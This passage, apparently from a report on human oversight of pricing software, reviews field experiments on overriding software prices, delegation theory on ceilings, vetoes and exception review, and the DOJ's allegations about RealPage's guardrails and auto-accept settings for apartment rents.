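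Before an override took effect, Zalando's software could compare the profit margin it predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own. The researchers used this to rank the overrides from worst to best. The first experiment covered only the worse half, which involved about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked a random selection of these overrides without telling the category managers. The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, Zalando blocked all overrides in randomly chosen groups of these products.

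The table shows how blocking overrides changed the results for products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all overrides | −38% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half | −21% | +11% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | −51% | −32% |

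Revenue fell in every case because the blocked overrides were discounts, and products sold less at the higher prices. Profit depended on which overrides Zalando blocked. In the first experiment, the blocked discounts had given up more margin than the extra sales were worth. In the second, blocking the better half of the overrides cost Zalando about a third of its profit on those products, so the category managers had been right to discount them.

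The 237% figure should be treated with some caution. With the overrides in place, one group of products in the first experiment made a profit and another made a loss, which makes a percentage change hard to interpret. The worse half in the second experiment was a similar sample, yet the estimated gain was only 11%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result there to limited statistical power, but this doesn't explain why the estimate was so much smaller. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. If a coat doesn't sell at the higher price, the retailer may have to discount it further later in the season.

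Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good overrides drew on knowledge of fashion trends that is hard to put into data. Some may also have helped because Zalando limits how far its software can change a price from one week to the next, while a manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can cut the price further. The bad overrides probably resulted largely from the single discount for all countries, since a price that clears jackets in one country can be needlessly low in another.

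Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found a similar split at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software forecast demand rather than recommending prices, but its merchants could overrule it in much the same way. They did so 71% of the time, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

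This is probably because new products have little sales history, so an experienced merchant knows things the software can't yet learn from the data. After several years of sales, the data contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, likewise reports that overrides improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain. It adds that overrides did harm when managers gave in to pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

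Habit can have a similar effect, even when the incentives are right. Zara paid its country managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, which was also what the software maximized. Before they had the software, managers marked products down whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or when merging two price groups would save work, and many of them continued to do so. Managers in own-store countries set exactly the recommended price 61.0% of the time and a lower one 22.6% of the time. In franchise countries, the figures were 46.4% and 38.5%. The software's median recommended markdown was zero, while the managers' median markdown was nearly 20%.

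Under Zara's rules, a price couldn't go back up during a sale, so a manager who cut a price too early couldn't undo it. The evidence that these overrides of the software's recommendations cost money is indirect. The software raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 trial in two countries, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca didn't measure how much each later override gained or lost.

Results like these also depend on what the company compares its staff's prices with. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust prices locally. Analysts calculated that centrally optimized prices for each market could have earned up to 27% more profit than the staff's prices did. This estimate is based on past data and assumes that customers would have responded to the new prices as predicted. But it suggests that staff who do well against a crude price list may do less well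 against good software.

The software can include some of the salespeople's expertise. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modeled each salesperson at a company that sells to other businesses, using that person's past prices. Each model had no more information than the salesperson about the cost of the material or the size of the order, but it applied that person's usual reasoning consistently. In a field experiment, the models' recommendations increased profits.

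None of these studies covers apartment rents, and all of them judge overrides by the seller's revenue, profit or forecasts, not by whether a person controlled the price. A property manager who turns down a profitable increase because a long-standing tenant can't afford it has controlled the price, even though the landlord loses money.

### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Most pricing software calculates its recommendations as if the user will follow them all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that this can produce bad advice. In their model, a person has a usual way of making decisions and follows the software's recommendations only some of the time:

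actual decisions = θ × recommended decisions + (1 − θ) × usual decisions

Here θ (theta) is the adherence level, the probability that the person follows a recommendation. It runs from 0 for someone who always ignores the software to 1 for someone who always follows it. The software looks for the recommendations that give the best results at that adherence level, instead of those that would be best if the person always followed them.

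Suppose an apartment listed at $2,200 a month is empty, and the manager is deciding whether to cut the rent to $2,000. If she cuts it now, the apartment rents immediately and earns $24,000 over the next 12 months. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that it rents immediately at $2,200 and earns $26,400. Otherwise, it stands empty for a month, and she can then cut the rent to $2,000 and earn $22,000 over the remaining 11 months. Waiting earns $24,200 on average, slightly more than cutting now.

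But this plan works only if she cuts the rent a month later. If her usual practice is to leave the rent alone, the apartment stays empty for three more months and earns only $17,600. The table compares the two pieces of advice for a manager who always follows the software and for one who follows it half the time.

| Advice today | Always follows | Follows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the rent now | $24,000 | $23,550 |
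| Wait a month, then cut if still empty | $24,200 | $23,100 |

For the manager who follows only half the advice, the software should recommend cutting now, because the better plan depends on a second step she may not take. In this example, the best advice changes when adherence falls below about 91%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, the best recommendation stays the same over a range of adherence levels and then switches. They also show that even rare departures from a plan can leave the user far worse off than either following it completely or never using the software. In other cases, combining the person's decisions with the software's does better than either alone.

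Adjusting recommendations to the people who use them has worked outside pricing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Sun and colleagues at Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommended a box size for each order. Workers often chose a smaller box because the software didn't account for goods that fold or compress. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to disagree. Workers then overruled the software 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

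Hotel pricing software can make prices worse by adjusting its recommendations to get a manager to act. A manager who finds it tiresome to change prices will ignore small improvements, while the software is designed to find the best price regardless of her effort. In the final version of *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, published in January 2026, Garcia and colleagues model this as a conflict of interest. They conclude that it biases the software's recommendations and leads managers to set worse prices. For example, if a room is priced at $150 and the best price is $155, but the manager ignores changes of $5, a recommendation of $165 might get her to act, and the room would then be too expensive. They also use their model, not a trial of full automation, to estimate what hotels would gain if the software set prices by itself.

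This kind of adjustment makes a recommendation harder to review. The manager of the example building takes $2,050 as the software's estimate of the best rent and corrects it for the roadworks. If the vendor has already adjusted the number for her habits, she is correcting the wrong figure, and if she starts to follow the software more often, the vendor's adjustment will be wrong too. The vendor could help by showing her both the rent the software would set by itself and the rent it recommends to her.

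## When limits beat approval, and how to combine them

Economists have studied the choice between limits and approval since the 1970s, under the name *delegation*. A principal (here the landlord) hands decisions to an agent (the software) that has more information about the market but a slightly different objective. The landlord can't pay the software to behave better, so she can only decide how much freedom to give it. Limits correspond to *interval delegation*, in which the agent may choose anything within a range. Approval corresponds to a *veto*, in which the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or falls back on a default, such as yesterday's price.

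Economists wrote this theory about people, such as division managers who want bigger budgets. Software doesn't want anything, but it can still have a *bias*, meaning a gap between the price it targets and the price the user would want if she had the same information. A vendor guardrail that passes on rent increases in full but only part of each decrease would push rents upward, much as a preference for high rents would.

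### What the theory assumes about limits

Holmström (1977) showed that a range with a cap is the best rule if every ideal decision within some span is equally likely, the loss grows with the square of the error, and the bias is constant. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces how later work relaxed these assumptions. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias change linearly with the ideal decision and found that a range is still best unless the bias changes steeply, in which case the principal should offer only two options. Martimort and Semenov (2006) kept the bias constant but allowed some ideal decisions to be more likely than others, and gave a condition under which a range is still best.

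In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) allowed any pattern of bias and found that a range is the best rule when the two sides' aims are close enough.

All these results assume that the principal sticks to her limits. If a landlord raises the ceiling whenever the software reaches it, the ceiling doesn't constrain the price. The results also assume that the agent knows everything relevant, which isn't true of software that has no data on next week's roadworks.

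### The best ceiling for biased software

Suppose the ideal rent for the one-bedrooms in the example building is equally likely to be anywhere from $1,800 to $2,200. To keep the algebra short, call $1,800 zero and $2,200 one, so that a difference of 0.1 is $40. The ideal rent is θ (theta), and the software aims for θ + b. The loss is the squared difference between the actual rent and θ, so a $40 error counts four times as much as a $20 error.

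Without limits, every rent is too high by b and the expected loss is b². With a ceiling c, the software charges θ + b when that is below c, and c otherwise. The expected loss becomes:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the days when the ceiling doesn't bind, and the second covers the days when it does. Raising the ceiling slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best ceiling, and putting it into the formula gives an expected loss of:

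b² − 4b³/3

Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, derives the same ceiling, 1 − b. When the ceiling binds, the ideal rent is between 1 − 2b and 1, and 1 − b is the midpoint of that range. The formula holds for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2, the software has no freedom left and charges $2,000 every day.

The ceiling removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss caused by bias. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted back into dollars.

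| Bias | Best ceiling | Days it binds | Loss removed | Typical error with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (b = 0.1) | $2,160 | 20% | 13% | $37 |
| $80 (b = 0.2) | $2,120 | 40% | 27% | $69 |
| $120 (b = 0.3) | $2,080 | 60% | 40% | $93 |
| $200 (b = 0.5) | $2,000 | 100% | 67% | $115 |

A ceiling does little against a small, steady bias because it affects only the highest rents. With a bias of $40, the rent is still $40 too high on four days out of five. Lowering the ceiling would correct the rent on more of those days, but it would hold the rent too low whenever the market was strong.

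A landlord who knew that the bias was $40 could do much better with a strategy setting that takes $40 off every recommendation. Delegation theory leaves out this remedy because a human agent would anticipate the deduction and ask for $40 more. Ordinary pricing software won't raise its recommendations to compensate unless its vendor retunes it. However, it is hard to find out how large the bias is.

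If the landlord can only guess at the bias, a single ceiling can be a sensible rule. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers a principal who could give agents different degrees of freedom according to their preferences. When large errors hurt her disproportionately, she should give them all the same cap. In the rent example, if the bias is equally likely to be zero or $80, the best ceiling is about $2,143. This is somewhat lower than the best ceiling for a known bias of $40, because the larger bias causes most of the losses.

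*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) studies a cap on the average of many decisions, which works much better against a constant bias. Suppose the landlord requires 100 rents to average no more than $2,000. Software biased toward setting every rent $40 too high would usually have to lower the average by about $40, and with squared losses its best response is to lower every rent by the same amount. If the ideal rents vary independently, the typical error falls from $40 to about $12. But rents in one city tend to move together. If they should all rise by $50, an average cap that nobody updates keeps all of them too low.

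### When approval is worth its cost

Now suppose the landlord drops the ceiling and has a person review every price. Each review costs k, measured in the same units as the loss. The reviewer sets a fraction q of the prices exactly right, and the rest pass uncorrected. The expected loss is (1 − q)b² + k, so approval beats the best ceiling only if:

k < qb² − 4b³/3

With a bias of $40, the right-hand side is negative when q is below about 13%, so a reviewer who corrects fewer prices than that does worse than the ceiling even if her time is free. With a bias of $120, she would have to correct more than 40% to do better than the ceiling.

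To put this in minutes, suppose that a $40 error costs the landlord $4 a day per floor plan and that the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour. Both figures are invented. If she corrects half the prices, approval beats the ceiling as long as she spends less than about three minutes on each. If she corrects a quarter of them, the break-even time drops to less than a minute per price.

A larger bias doesn't always strengthen the case for approval. For a reviewer who corrects half the prices, approval has its biggest advantage over the ceiling when the bias is $100, and no advantage once the bias reaches $150. As the bias grows, the best ceiling removes a growing share of the loss, while the reviewer still corrects only half the prices.

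The hotel data that Garcia and colleagues analyzed suggest that q can be very low in practice. Managers at the nine hotels changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendations changed four times as often. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from mispricing by only 1–2%, compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often.

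These estimates come from a model of the hotels that assumes the software has the same objective as the hotel, more revenue. In the model, the only bias in the software's recommendations is exaggeration meant to get busy managers to act, which full automation makes unnecessary. A landlord who suspects the vendor of favoring high rents can't assume that automation would help as much.

She also doesn't have to give up the ceiling to have approval. If the best ceiling stays in place and the reviewer checks the prices that result, review is worthwhile whenever:

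k < q(b² − 4b³/3)

The right-hand side is positive for any q above zero, so free review helps whenever it catches any errors. The 13% threshold applies only if the landlord removes the limits when she introduces approval. If she keeps both, and we assume a bias of $40 and the same invented costs, a reviewer who corrects half the prices can spend about three and a half minutes on each price.

So far the reviewer has known the ideal rent whenever she made a correction. If she has to estimate it, her own errors replace the software's. Let s be her typical error, and suppose she is as likely to be too high as too low. Approval then beats the best ceiling only if:

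k < q(b² − s²) − 4b³/3

If the software's bias is $40, she must replace about 18% of the prices for free review to beat the ceiling when her typical error is $20, and about 30% when it is $30. Once her error passes $37, the ceiling does better than free review even if she replaces every price. This fits the field results from retailers, where overrides helped most on products where people's knowledge was better than the data.

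### When the reviewer can only refuse

Refusing a recommendation often restores yesterday's price. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $40 more than the ideal rent, and the reviewer knows the ideal rent but can't enter it. She should refuse whenever $2,000 is closer to the ideal than the recommendation is, which happens when the ideal is between $1,960 and $2,040.

This reduces the expected loss by 4b³/3, the same amount as the best ceiling. Each rule replaces the software's price with a fixed figure on the days when the ideal rent is within $40 of that figure. So a flawless, unpaid reviewer does only as well as a ceiling of $2,160, and she does worse if she misses a price or has to be paid. The result is the same for any previous rent between $1,840 and $2,160. For a previous rent outside that interval, her veto achieves even less.

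A veto does worse still against an agent that plans around it. Suppose the agent proposes $2,050. The reviewer doesn't know the ideal rent, but she knows the agent's proposals run $40 above it. She infers an ideal of $2,010 and refuses, because $2,000 is closer to that than $2,050 is. By the same reasoning, she would refuse any increase of less than $80. An agent that expected this would ask for more, and she could no longer infer the ideal rent from its proposals.

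Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict between the two sides is extreme. In Mylovanov's restatement for a fixed default p₀, giving the agent full freedom beats keeping the veto whenever the agent's bias b is at most (1 − p₀)/3. If the default is yesterday's rent of $2,000, the landlord should give up the veto for any bias up to about $67, and if yesterday's rent was $2,140, the cutoff is $20. For larger biases, keeping the veto is better, provided the landlord isn't too averse to risk.

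But a veto can match the best ceiling if the landlord chooses the default herself. Mylovanov proves that in this example the right default is 1 − b, or $2,160. If the software proposes $2,100, the reviewer infers that the ideal rent is $2,060 and approves, because refusing would set the rent $100 too high. If the software proposes $2,190, she refuses and the rent becomes $2,160. A lower default would lead her to refuse increases she should accept, and a higher one could let the software get rents above the best ceiling. A "keep yesterday's price" button makes yesterday's price the default, though nobody chose it for this purpose.

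Two other papers make a better case for the veto. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that a veto can beat full freedom at any feasible level of disagreement if it stops the agent from making poor proposals. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei) considers an agent that always wants the same thing, like software that favored the highest rent in every market. For such an agent, a veto is an optimal rule if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo.

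Much of this disagreement depends on whether refusals improve later proposals. An employee whose ideas keep being refused may stop bringing bad ones. Most pricing software will recommend $2,050 whether or not anyone is likely to refuse it, so refusals can improve its recommendations only if the vendor responds by changing the software, and the vendor may make them worse. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotel software exaggerated price changes by a factor of 1.2 on average, and by between 1.05 and 1.5 at individual hotels. At 1.2, the software would recommend a $12 increase when its own information supported $10.

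### Exception review

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) provides the theory for exception review, in which a person sees only the prices outside the limits. In the model, the agent can choose any action up to a threshold. To go beyond it, the agent can ask for an audit, which costs money but reveals the truth. The agent then gets the action that is best for the principal. Halac and Yared call this rule a threshold with an escape clause.

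They prove that this is the best rule if audits are cheap enough, and that auditing every case is never best, however cheap audits are. An audit corrects the case being audited, and it also stops agents with weaker cases from getting a high figure by pretending to have a strong one. When audits cost more, the principal may do better to audit only the middle of the range, but then she must promise to sometimes accept decisions she knows are inefficient. If she can't make that promise credible, the escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worth doing.

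Similar rules exist outside pricing software. Lo and colleagues (2016), whom Halac and Yared cite, studied salespeople who can grant discounts up to a set percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, find the same structure in world trade rules. A government can set any tariff below its negotiated cap but can exceed the cap only by showing that circumstances justify it.

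A retailer can build exception review into individual pricing rules. Omnia's *Price Approval Flow* describes a tool that lets the retailer set an approval threshold for a whole branch of its pricing strategy, such as all dishwashers, or for a single rule within it. In one example, a rule that matches a competitor's price needs approval only if the new price is more than 5% below the current one. A second rule always needs approval because it might match the only relevant competitor unnecessarily. A third runs without review because there are no competitors and the price won't change.

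Flagged prices go to a dashboard where staff can approve, reject or edit them, one at a time or in bulk. The tool flags only prices that cross the retailer's thresholds, despite Omnia's promise that "nothing slips through the cracks". The 5% threshold in the example applies only to cuts, so it would miss a mistaken increase or a long run of smaller cuts.

Exception review is also poorly suited to finding a steady bias. In the rent example with a $40 bias, suppose the software holds a rent at the best ceiling until someone reviews it. The held rents have a typical error of $23, because some are too high and others too low, while every rent that passes automatically is $40 too high. The reviewer therefore spends her time on prices where the limit has already removed two-thirds of the loss. She can do more good when the exceptions come from a data error or a sudden change in the market, since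 those can produce very large mistakes.

### How wide to make the band

The width of the band determines how many prices a person has to review. Suppose a landlord has ten buildings like the example, with 100 floor plans that each get one recommendation a day. The recommended daily changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2%, and each review takes three minutes. All these numbers are invented.

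| Changes that pass automatically | Reviews a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% either way | 62 | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Up to 2% | 32 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Up to 3% | 13 | 40 minutes |
| Up to 4% | 5 | 14 minutes |
| Up to 5% | 1 | 4 minutes |

Widening the band from 2% to 3% saves nearly an hour a day. But the workload rises sharply in an unsettled market. If the standard deviation doubles to 4%, the 3% band produces 45 reviews a day, which take more than two hours. A landlord who staffs for an ordinary day will fall behind in the weeks when review matters most, so she needs to decide beforehand which prices can wait.

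A manager who is sent a large price change may not examine it. When the hotel managers studied by Garcia and colleagues changed a price, they chose exactly the recommended price 84% of the time. That rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price. Some of those large changes were surely right. Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to very busy managers, who are prompted to act by a large change but are more likely to copy the recommendation than to work out their own price. If apartment managers behave similarly, exception review will send them the prices they are most likely to approve without examining.

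### Limits on the reviewer

A limit can also block a person's pricing errors rather than only warn about them. *November 2024 enhancements* (Normoyle, 2024) describes such a limit in hotel software from Access, a British company. The hotel sets a lowest and highest price for manual overrides. If an employee types an extra zero, the cell turns red, a message shows the limit, and the software won't save or publish the price. An administrator can change the limits for special circumstances.

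The reviewer's range has to be wider than the software's. Suppose the software can raise the rent on one-bedrooms to $2,200 and sends anything higher to the manager. If her overrides also stop at $2,200, she can't approve $2,300 even when a large new employer has opened nearby and the higher rent is right. She could have a range of $1,700 to $2,500, with a regional manager deciding anything outside it. That range would stop her from adding an extra zero by mistake, but not from typing $2,400 when she meant $2,040.

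Narrow limits on people also weaken their incentive to gather information. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to make an effort to learn the facts, and point out that one with little control over the decision has little to gain from learning more. A manager who can move the rent by only $10 has little reason to spend the morning finding out what the building across the street charges.

### Random checks inside the band

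Prices that pass automatically also need some review, because the number of exceptions is a poor indicator of bias. For the 100 floor plans with the 3% band, an error that added 0.2% to every recommended change would raise the expected number of exceptions over 30 days from about 401 to about 407. Chance alone would often move the total by 20 or more. The error would also change the exceptions from about 200 increases and 200 cuts to about 242 increases and 164 cuts, but a rising market would do the same. To tell the error from a rising market, somebody has to judge independently what the rent should be.

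The exceptions are also a poor sample for measuring bias. A recommendation above the limit is more likely than most to be too high by accident, because such errors help push it over. A manager who reviewed only those prices would overestimate an upward bias, and one who reviewed only the large cuts could conclude that the software's prices were generally too low.

The landlord can get a fair sample by having a computer pick a few prices at random each day from those that passed. The reviewer should again enter her own rent before she sees the software's, so that she can't accept it without thinking. In a related result by Ball and Gao, the principal forbids decisions close to the one the agent would make if he had learned nothing, which gives the agent more reason to find out the facts.

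The number of checks the reviewer needs depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the difference between her rents and the software's varies by about $60 from check to check for reasons other than bias. After n checks, the average difference has a standard error of $60/√n. A $40 bias is twice the standard error after nine checks, but a $10 bias takes 144 checks to reach that level. At five checks a day, which take 15 minutes in total, the larger bias would show up in about two days and the smaller one in about a month. These figures assume that the reviewer is unbiased. If she habitually sets rents $10 too low, unbiased software will appear to set them $10 too high, so the landlord should have at least two people do the checks.

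If the checks show that rents run $40 too high, the landlord should ask the vendor for the cause and, until the cause is fixed, use a strategy setting to take $40 off every recommendation. Narrowing the band is the wrong remedy. Going from 3% to 2% would more than double the number of reviews, and most of the biased rents would still pass without one.

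## How vendors chose and steered the settings

A landlord can correct biased software through its settings only if the settings do what she expects and she chose their values herself. Vendors can interfere with both conditions, because they pick the starting values, advise customers on when to change them, and build in rules that affect the price whatever the settings are.

Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Justice's antitrust complaint against RealPage, filed in August 2024 and amended in January 2025. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said the deal was necessary to avoid protracted litigation, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*. The allegations below remain untested, and the government's lawyers chose which of RealPage's internal documents to quote.

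### From 0% to "accept all"

Landlords could change the preset auto-accept limits of 3% a day and 8% a week, or switch the feature off, but RealPage influenced that choice. The Department of Justice quotes RealPage's internal guidance for setting up a new customer: "AUTO ACCEPT should be confirmed as 'on' with parameters in place".

RealPage trained its pricing advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to switch auto-accept on with limits of 0%. At that setting the feature never accepts a price change, so the property manager still decides on every one. Once the feature was on, an advisor only had to convince the landlord to raise the limits. Training material for AIRM described the goal as building enough trust for clients to let auto-accept run with very wide limits, which it equated with "accept all recommendations". Advisors learned to have an "accountability conversation" with clients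 who resisted.

A small rise in the limit can hand most of the decisions to the software. In the earlier example of a landlord with 100 floor plans, if an advisor persuades her to raise the limit from 0% to the preset 3%, she loses nearly nine in ten of her reviews. Raising it further to 5% removes only another 12 reviews a day.

It can still be sensible for a landlord to start at 0%, to see how the software behaves before trusting it with any prices. But she then needs a reason to widen the limit that doesn't come from someone whose employer wants it wide. She could decide at the start to go to 1% if a month of random checks shows no sign of bias, and to stay at 0% otherwise.

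RealPage denies pressuring anyone. It says that customers have "100% discretion to accept or reject" recommendations and are never punished for declining them (RealPage, 2024). It also warns customers that always agreeing with the model may be a sign of ineffective use, advice it has given since at least 2022 (RealPage, *Revenue Management FAQs*, 2022).

That warning is hard to reconcile with the alleged training material. The government doesn't date the training, so the two may come from different periods. The FAQs date from October 2022, the month when, according to RealPage, false claims about its software began to circulate. Both sides agree that a landlord could turn auto-accept off, but they disagree about how hard RealPage worked to discourage landlords from doing so.

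### What the landlord agreed to measure

According to the Department of Justice, landlords who used RealPage's advisory service also agreed to quote prospective tenants only rents from the software, to change their leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth, and to officially judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy.

Suppose the example building has 40 one-bedrooms. If it leases 38 of them at $2,000, it collects $76,000 a month. If it leases 36 at $2,150, it collects $77,400. The second result has higher revenue but lower occupancy. A landlord who prefers a full building can still set a high target occupancy, but her agents' pay and her official measure of success now favor the result with more vacancies.

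RealPage also told landlords to eliminate *concessions*, which are discounts such as a free month's rent. A landlord who gives them up loses a way to charge less than the software recommends. For example, one free month on a 12-month lease at $2,000 a month lowers the effective rent to about $1,833, even if the software would never recommend less than $1,900.

A 2023 RealPage presentation showed the share of apartments with concessions, such as free months of rent, falling from about 30% in 2013 to under 15%. RealPage's advice may have contributed, but landlords also offer fewer concessions when apartments are easy to rent, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

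### One floor plan under the built-in rules

The auto-accept limits applied to recommendations that RealPage's guardrails had already changed. The example of the 40 one-bedrooms in a slow season shows how these rules interact. Its numbers are invented, but the rules are the ones the Department of Justice describes.

The landlord has set a sustainable capacity of 38, meaning that she wants to lease 38 of the 40 apartments. With 28 already leased, she needs ten more leases. Yesterday's rent was $2,000, and competitors' leases produce a market range of $1,900 to $2,300. The software estimates how many leases she would sign at each rent:

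| Rent | New leases | Monthly rent from new leases |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 10 | $18,000 |
| $1,850 | 9 | $16,650 |
| $1,900 | 8 | $15,200 |
| $2,050 | 8 | $16,400 |
| $2,100 | 7 | $14,700 |

To sign ten leases, the landlord would have to charge $1,800, but the market minimum, the hard floor described earlier, keeps the recommendation at $1,900 or more. At $1,900 she would sign only eight leases and miss her target.

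**Reduced lease targets.** Under the next rule, which RealPage called "revenue protection", the software lowers the target when it predicts that demand is too low to reach it. Here it would lower the target from ten leases to eight and then look for the rent that earns the most from eight. Since eight tenants would sign at any rent from $1,900 to $2,050, it recommends $2,050, an increase of $50, even though the landlord is short of tenants. By the software's estimates, she would have collected $1,600 a month more by cutting the rent to $1,800.

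Some landlords complained about recommendations like this. In May 2022, one objected that AIRM was recommending increases despite a forecast shortage of leases. In June 2023, another told RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because the software wasn't cutting rents by much even though the landlord had many apartments to fill in the busy summer season. RealPage replied that the model still projected more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher prices.

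Landlords couldn't switch revenue protection off. In the May 2022 case, the pricing advisor suggested the landlord lower its sustainable capacity instead. In the example, that would mean changing it from 38 to 36. The software would then target the eight leases the landlord had asked for, and it could still recommend $2,050. Sustainable capacity is a user setting, but the landlord would have changed it to match a decision the software had already made.

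RealPage says that its software never recommends withholding vacant apartments and that buildings using it have lower vacancy rates than the national average. The first claim could be literally true, because revenue protection leaves every apartment on the market and changes only the price. But in the example, the new price leaves two more apartments empty than the landlord wanted. The lower vacancy rates don't rule out that the software increases vacancies, because RealPage's customers may run buildings that would fill more easily than average without it.

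**The governor.** Next, the software calculates that demand has weakened and the best rent has dropped to $2,000. It also forecasts less revenue than the day before. The governor then recommends the recent average rent, say $2,040, instead of $2,000.

This can keep rents too high even when the market isn't falling. Suppose the best rent alternates between $2,020 on stronger days and $1,980 on weaker ones, for an average of $2,000. The governor recommends $2,020 on the stronger days and the recent average on the weaker ones. If that average is $2,000, the recommendations average $2,010, which is $10 too high. If the software instead averages its own recent recommendations, the excess grows toward $20, because each high recommendation raises the next average.

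In the settlement, the Department of Justice uses the same name for something else, defining a "governor guardrail" as a feature that limits the daily change in a recommendation to a certain percentage. The complaint mentions such a limit only briefly, as a 5% cap on some increases. These may be two parts of one feature. A landlord with a 3% auto-accept limit could therefore have two daily limits on the same rent, her own and RealPage's, at different stages of the calculation.

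Demand picks up and eight tenants sign, so 36 of the 40 apartments are leased. Because the landlord lowered her sustainable capacity to 36, the software treats the floor plan as sold out, although four apartments are still empty. Under its sold-out rule, it recommends the highest rent that competitors charge, $2,300.

The Department of Justice alleges that before 2022, this rule aimed for 95% of the highest rent the building had recently achieved for the same floor plan. If that rent was $2,200, the old rule would have recommended $2,090. A nearly full building has a reason to ask for more, since it can wait for a tenant who will pay, but the new rule based its figure on competitors' rents, even if none of the building's own tenants had ever paid that much. RealPage later at least considered changing the new rule because it made rents volatile and caused large increases.

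The two user settings now have opposing effects. Lowering sustainable capacity triggered the sold-out rule two leases early, while the auto-accept limit keeps the rent from jumping from $2,040 to $2,300 in one day. With partial auto-accept and the preset limits, though, the rent would still reach $2,300 in the second week.

Suppose the manager refuses the increase and keeps the rent at $2,040. A prospective tenant then asks for a 12-month lease, which would end in a month when many other leases also end. The software's lease-expiration pricing adds $40, raising the quote to $2,080. An 11-month lease, which avoids that month, still costs $2,040.

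The purpose is reasonable. If too many leases end at once, the landlord has to fill many apartments at the same time and may have to cut rents. But the software only added premiums and didn't offer discounts on leases ending in months when few others did. If a quarter of the tenants pay the $40 premium, the average rent is $10 above the price the manager chose. Adding $40 discounts on an equal number of leases would also steer tenants away from crowded months, and it would keep the average at her price.

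Landlords did control part of this rule. They could choose whether to use a setting called "market seasonality", which made the premiums also depend on competitors' expected vacancies. RealPage trained them to turn it on, and one of the country's largest landlords used it at 98% of its properties.

RealPage denies that these rules pushed rents up. It says its software recommends increases, decreases and no change, depending on the landlord's objectives. That is compatible with the government's account, because a rule that blocks some cuts still allows others. WRE News' *RealPage Pushes Back at Feds’ Antitrust Lawsuit Claims* reported that Weissman went further and said the software doesn't drive rents above what a competitive market would produce. The example can't settle that question, because it concerns a single building, and the effect on a whole market depends on how many landlords use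 the software and follow its recommendations.

According to *Data Debate*, RealPage also says in its defense that customers could remove nonpublic competitor data from their pricing. If doing so removed both the market minimum and the sold-out rule's link to competitors' rents, landlords had more control than the complaint suggests. But to use that control, they would have needed to know that the data had caused a recommendation they disliked. The landlord who thought the model was broken apparently didn't realize that revenue protection was working as designed.

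### When rivals know each other's limits

A landlord that sets a limit without the vendor's help may still be influenced by a competitor. In January 2018, the director of revenue management at Willow Bridge, a large property manager, asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how Greystar used auto-accept in YieldStar. According to the Department of Justice, her counterpart gave her Greystar's standard daily and weekly limits and the days of the week it used the feature. Greystar's director later testified that she had shared them because the other director was a "colleague".

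Her testimony makes this one of the better-supported allegations in the case. It doesn't prove that Willow Bridge copied the numbers, and the complaint doesn't allege that.

The Department of Justice alleges that another exchange did lead to a change. In September 2020, Camden and LivCor, two more large landlords, told each other how much they were raising rents for tenants who renewed. Camden then decided to raise one of its caps on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. From November 2021, the two companies also discussed their maximum renewal increases, including the limits they used in particular markets.

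A competitor's cap is useful to a landlord because it shows how much that competitor is willing to raise rents. Suppose the example building caps renewal increases at 6%, so it can ask a tenant paying $2,000 for at most $2,120. If the manager learns that the building across the street allows 10%, she has less reason to fear that a higher renewal offer will send her tenants there. Raising her own cap to 10% would allow her to ask for $2,200. Each building's staff would still have entered its cap, but tenants would no longer have the protection of two separate decisions. The settlement counts a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive information, along with its rents and vacancies.

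Matching limits don't prove that landlords have talked to each other. Two landlords who never changed the presets would both have 3% a day and 8% a week. An auditor checking whether the limits were independent would have to find out how each landlord arrived at them.

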